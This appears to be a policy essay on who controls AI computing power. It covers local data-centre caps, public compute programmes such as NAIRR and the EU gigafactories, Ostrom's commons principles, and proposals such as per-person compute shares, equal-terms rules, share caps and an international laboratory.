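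In a CBS News exit poll, a majority of voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and they tended to oppose a data centre nearby. Those who expected AI to help society were more open to one. Distrust of AI seems to be part of the opposition, but some people may have come to dislike AI because they were angry about a local project, and one poll isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

The local effects of data centres clearly mattered to voters too. Brionté McCorkle, who runs the advocacy group Georgia Conservation Voters, thinks the anger over data centres reflects wider anger about the cost of living. According to CBS News, a Cornell study in *Nature Energy* found that the rising energy costs from AI data centres in 2025 fell hardest on poorer rural households. Voters also complained about water, noise and the loss of farmland.

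The opposition crosses party lines, though it may have helped Democrats more. Most Republicans told CBS News they didn't want a data centre in their area, but they voted mainly for Republican candidates. The conservative group Humans First, which campaigns on AI, found that Georgia counties with large data-centre projects shifted 3.3 points further left than the median. Fast-growing suburbs attract both data centres and new voters, so the projects may not have caused the shift.

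The measures voters passed regulate buildings, whatever those voters thought of AI. A 25-megawatt cap applies equally to a data centre that trains models and one that stores photographs. It also leaves room for substantial AI work. At 16-bit precision and 30 percent utilisation, the 23,000 H100-equivalents that fit under the cap could match the outside estimate of GPT-4's training compute in about five weeks. The cap excludes the much larger clusters that frontier developers now use, but they can build those in another town.

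Local limits could influence research indirectly if they made compute scarcer everywhere. The developer's executives would still choose what to give up, and they might cut long-term research or safety work before service to paying customers. A state could try to attach conditions about research to its permits, but it would struggle to check what the chips were being used for. The conditions that Hinojosa, Haaland and Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, have described concern labour, energy, water and costs, not which models a data centre may train.

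## Could compute be owned or shared publicly?

Several governments give researchers free or cheap time on AI chips, but their programmes have far fewer chips than frontier developers do. The main American programme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), began as a pilot in January 2024. The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads it and says it has included more than 800 research projects and over 25 private partners so far.

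### Public programmes in 2026

NAIRR pools time on computers that universities, federal laboratories and companies run. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists federally supported systems with 1,360 chips of the H100 generation and about 900 older A100s. Together they provide roughly 1,650 H100-equivalents, about a thousandth of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Some of these systems also serve other NSF programmes. Horizon, a new machine in Texas designed to have about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, could add about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

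To turn the pilot into a lasting service, NSF has awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR operations centre, according to Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026). The money pays for coordination, a website and user support, not for chips. By comparison, OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which equals the centre's annual budget every 75 minutes. NAIRR has no permanent status in law, although senators from both parties reintroduced a bill this year to grant it, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

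Europe has larger machines. EuroHPC, a joint body of the European Union and participating countries, supports 19 AI Factories, supercomputing centres that serve researchers, start-ups and other companies. Digitalic's *Gigafactory AI, l'Europa apre il bando da 30 miliardi* (2026) gives their average size as 25,000 chips. That seems too high, because the most powerful machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 chips, each roughly equal to an H100.

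In July EuroHPC invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 chips. If each chip did the work of 2.5 H100s, seven sites would have 1.75 million H100-equivalents, as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The minimum requirement looks weaker because, according to Libertatea's *Fabricile AI ale Europei primesc undă verde*, a site must first match Europe's strongest AI Factory and later triple that capacity. Seven sites that only met this requirement would have about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

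EuroHPC plans to choose the winning bids in early 2027, and the gigafactories must open within 18 months of contract signing, according to Qazinform's *EU opens race to build next generation AI Gigafactories*. If the world's working stock of chips keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will reach about 280 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028. Even the larger version of the plan would supply less than 1 percent of that.

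The gigafactories' announced cost is over €30 billion, of which at least €20 billion should come from private investors. The EU could contribute up to €5 billion, but only €1 billion of that is for the first phase. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) likewise reports that only about €1 billion is committed, and notes that the chips will still be American. Most of the public money depends on an EU budget that governments have yet to negotiate.

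Public control of the gigafactories will also be limited. Industry-led consortia will build and operate them, while EuroHPC and member states buy access time, according to Bug's *Europska unija pokrenula natječaj za AI gigatvornice*. Public bodies can decide who uses the time they buy, but the consortia keep control of everything else unless the contracts provide otherwise.

The UK's AI Research Resource began with two machines. Isambard-AI in Bristol cost £225 million and has 5,448 chips of the same type as JUPITER's, while Dawn in Cambridge has about 1,000 Intel chips. The government wants to expand the programme twentyfold by 2030, to perhaps 120,000 H100-equivalents. India instead subsidises time on chips that private cloud companies own. By late 2025 those companies had offered about 38,000 chips, many weaker than an H100, at an average price of around $0.75 an hour. California is still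 planning its public cluster, CalCompute.

| Programme | H100-equivalents | Compared with OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025 | Public cost | Who may apply | Who allocates the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (federal systems) | About 1,650 | 0.1% | $35 million for operations; machines funded separately | US-based researchers and teachers | Expert reviewers and a committee of providers |
| JUPITER (Europe's largest AI Factory) | About 24,000 | 1.4% | About €500 million | Researchers, public bodies and companies | EuroHPC and German research bodies |
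| EU gigafactories (planned) | 0.5 to 1.75 million | 29 to 100% | Up to €10 billion | Researchers, public bodies and companies | Consortia; public bodies for the hours they buy |
| UK AI Research Resource | About 6,000 | 0.3% | £225 million for Isambard-AI | Researchers and smaller companies | The government and its research funding agency |
| IndiaAI Mission | Probably under 38,000 | At most 2% | About $1.2 billion for the whole mission | Researchers, students, start-ups and public bodies | The government, through an approval panel |

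### From application to award

Suppose a university team wants to test five versions of a training method on a model with a billion parameters. Researchers have trained a model of that size on four GPUs in 18 days, or 1,728 GPU-hours, so the team needs about 8,600 GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $17,000.

The team sends NAIRR a proposal of no more than three pages. The lead researcher must work through an eligible organisation in the United States. The team must use its computing time within 12 months and publish its results openly. At least two reviewers judge the proposal in a roughly monthly round. They consider the team's experience, whether the method is feasible, whether the project needs NAIRR's resources and is ready to start, and how well it fits NAIRR's focus areas. Those areas include interpretability and security, sensitive data, scientific simulation and open-source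 tools.

If the reviewers approve a proposal, a matching committee chooses the machine. Every provider, including the companies, has a representative on the committee, which can reduce the request. A team that wants only government-funded machines can ask to keep its proposal hidden from private partners, which could matter if the team plans to study one of those partners' models. Teams should get a decision within three months and access one to three weeks later.

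NAIRR makes about 360 awards a year. If the federal systems served only these projects, each could have an average of four or five H100-equivalents for a year. At 30 percent utilisation, that would provide less than a four-hundredth of the compute that outsiders think GPT-4's training used. Companies add to this capacity, but they can withdraw. In January 2026 the offers from Amazon, Google Cloud and Nvidia's cloud were all "on pause". NAIRR may also remove a partner's resources once it has committed them to projects, according to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*.

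There is little evidence on whether NAIRR changes which research gets done. NSF counts the projects it supports, but some of the teams might have found chips elsewhere. A better test would compare teams that narrowly won an award with teams that narrowly missed one. The rules probably have some influence, because they reward openness and favour subjects that companies may neglect. Their emphasis on readiness and experience also favours established teams, though NAIRR now offers newcomers small trial awards within two weeks.

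In at least one case, public compute has changed what researchers build. In 2022, an open scientific collaboration released BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters that it had trained on a French public supercomputer. Few universities could have paid for the training themselves.

### Ostrom's conditions for sharing

The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people who share a pasture will ruin it, because each herder gains from adding an animal while everyone bears the damage. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied real fisheries, forests and irrigation systems and found many that their users had managed well for centuries. In Valencia, for example, farmers elect the officials who run their canals, and a weekly court of farmers settles disputes over water. Ostrom's book *Governing the Commons* (1990) identified eight principles that lasting arrangements tend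 to share. Four matter most for compute:

- **Clear boundaries:** everyone knows what the resource is and who may use it.
- **Rules made by users:** most people affected by the rules can help change them.
- **Monitoring:** the people who check on use are users themselves or answer to them.
- **Graduated sanctions:** a small or first offence brings a small penalty, and repeated offences bring larger ones.

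*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies all eight to AI. Compute is like irrigation water in that when one team uses an hour of it, other teams can't use that hour. But locking a user out of a computer is much easier than keeping a farmer away from a river. The usual danger with compute is therefore that its owner excludes people, so someone has to create a shared pool deliberately.

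NAIRR defines who can use it more clearly than what they can use, because companies add and withdraw their offers. Monitoring is easy because a computing centre can record every job, but the monitors answer to the centre and its funders. The biggest gap is that administrators make the rules on eligibility and the allocation of time, so Garrido-Merchán classes NAIRR as only a "quasi-commons". EuroHPC divides authority between national and European bodies, as Ostrom advised for large systems, but it also gives users little say. Garrido-Merchán concludes that public programmes could leave the compute bottleneck "relieved without being democratized".

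NAIRR's new operations centre plans a user forum and feedback channels so that researchers can advise it, but Bruch doesn't mention any power for them to change the rules. Researchers have more power in Germany, where they elect the review boards of the main research funder, the DFG, every four years. Elected boards could still favour large, established fields, and they wouldn't represent members of the public affected by the research.

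Garrido-Merchán rates sanctions as one of the weakest areas, because shared AI projects can do little to a member who breaks the rules except exclude them. The ratings are his own judgement, and he says they are not measurements. Milder penalties look easy to add for compute, since some supercomputing centres already take back hours that projects leave unused. A centre could first warn a team, then lower its priority, cut its hours and finally suspend it.

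### A compute allotment for each person

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in a 2024 podcast that the future might look more like "universal basic compute" than universal basic income. Everyone would get a slice of the compute behind a future model and could use, sell or donate it, for instance to cancer research.

Dividing the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 equally among 8.2 billion people would have given each person about 17 H100-hours a year, worth about $34. If the stock grew 2.6-fold a year, each person's share would reach about 2,000 hours a year by the end of 2030, though each hour would probably be worth much less. A developer could share its compute this way voluntarily, but only governments could force every owner to contribute, perhaps through a tax paid in compute.

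The strongest objection to giving each person a share of compute is that most people would sell it. After Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, many sold them cheaply and a few buyers gained control of valuable firms. Compute would probably go back to the AI companies in the same way, leaving everyone else with a small income. A ban on sales would prevent this but would make the share nearly worthless to people who had no use for it. Even people who kept their share would have no say in how the developer trained the model or what it allowed them to do.

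### Equal terms, caps and separation

Other proposals would leave compute in private hands but restrict its owners. Vipra and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, made two such proposals in *Computational Power and AI* (2023). They doubted that public compute alone would reduce concentration, because a national programme might buy its capacity from the big cloud companies.

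One of their proposals would require cloud companies to serve all customers on equal terms, as railways and telephone companies have had to. Google couldn't then give its own AI laboratory or a favoured partner better access than a competitor. Congress would probably need to pass a law and let the Federal Trade Commission or a new regulator enforce it. Equal terms wouldn't increase the supply of chips, so in a shortage the company would still have to ration them by price or by queue, and the richest customers would do best either way. Electricity customers already have legal protection against undue discrimination, but they still wait years for a connection.

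They also proposed separating cloud businesses from model development. One precedent is a 1906 law that barred US railways from carrying most goods they had produced, so that they couldn't favour their own mines. A court could order a separation after an antitrust case, or Congress could require one. Google would then have to sell either its cloud business or DeepMind. Developers would no longer rent from a competitor that can see their prices and plans.

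Separation could also reduce the supply of compute to independent developers. SpaceX builds its own models and rents chips to Anthropic, so a strict rule would force it to give up one of these businesses. If it kept the models, Anthropic would lose a major supplier. DeepMind would have to rent compute, as OpenAI does, and would face the same risk of hold-up when its leases ended.

A cap on each company's share of compute would limit concentration more directly. From 1994 to 2003, the US Federal Communications Commission capped how much radio spectrum one mobile company could hold in each market. At the end of 2025, the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents, including chips that weren't yet running. A 15 percent cap would have limited each company to 3 million, so Google would have had to give up about 2 million of its 5 million. US competition law can block mergers, but it doesn't normally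 stop a company from growing by building more, so a cap would need new legislation.

The main difficulty is choosing what to cap. A limit on ownership would miss OpenAI, which rents nearly all its chips, and Google could avoid it by selling chips to an investor and leasing them back. A limit on use would cover both cases, but a developer whose products became popular enough to reach it would have to turn away customers or cut research.

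### A single international laboratory

Some researchers want governments to develop the most advanced AI together. The usual model is CERN, the European physics laboratory founded in 1954. Its member states contribute according to national income and have one vote each. Its founding treaty rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. CERN's annual budget is under $2 billion, and an AI laboratory would need at least 25 times that to match OpenAI's compute spending.

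A laboratory could compete with companies or replace them. In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed replacing them with a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member governments would ban everyone else from doing so, and could enforce the ban through the chip supply chain and by inspecting large data centres, which are hard to hide. But any major power that refused to join could continue alone. The proposal explicitly leaves political feasibility aside.

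Voting would be just as hard to settle. The United States hosts most of the world's AI compute, and it is unlikely to hand that advantage to a council where it has one vote. Intelsat, an international satellite consortium founded in 1964, allocated votes by investment, and the United States began with about 61 percent. The United States might join an AI laboratory under the same rule, but other members would then be paying for a laboratory that one government controlled.

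### How large should a public provider be?

At $2 per chip-hour, a public fleet as large as OpenAI's at the end of 2025 would cost about $30 billion a year, more than three times NSF's budget. Whoever ran it could decide which researchers got access to frontier-scale computing, and a government might use it against its opponents. Forethought opposes merging AI development into one national project partly for this reason. A programme the size of NAIRR poses little of that danger, but it is too small to build an alternative to the companies' models.

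Public compute could serve a more modest purpose. Marciniak argues that researchers need only enough compute to test companies' claims and develop alternatives without depending on those companies. Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, expects her agency to be "priced out" of the highest end, according to FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*. She wants researchers to stay "in shooting distance" so that a promising idea can move on to a larger test.

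A fleet 1 percent the size of OpenAI's, or about 17,000 H100-equivalents, would cost roughly $300 million a year. Under the earlier assumptions, it could repeat GPT-4's estimated training run about eight times a year. That is enough to check many claims about how training methods work at large scale. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the fleet would have to grow with the industry to remain useful.

A government could also divide a larger public fleet among several providers. If one provider rejected a researcher, they could try another, and no single official could cut off everyone. NSF's new $100 million programme will support up to ten state or regional hubs, whose members pool money and equipment from universities, states, philanthropists and companies. NSF will pay mainly for coordination and training. But the hubs would be less independent than they appear if they all needed NSF's support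 and Nvidia's chips. Dividing the fleet also makes a very large training run harder, because several providers would have to agree and link their machines.

Independent allocation boards are meant to keep politicians from choosing projects. NAIRR has an Allocations Working Group that organises reviews and awards, but teams funded through grants or cooperative agreements lead the pilot's working groups, according to NAIRR Pilot's *management and governance*. A more independent board would give its members fixed terms, publish reasons for its decisions and allow appeals. Users could elect some of its members, and very large jobs could require approval from outside the board. The board would also need funding guaranteed for several years, because none of these measures would help if a government stopped paying for the machines.
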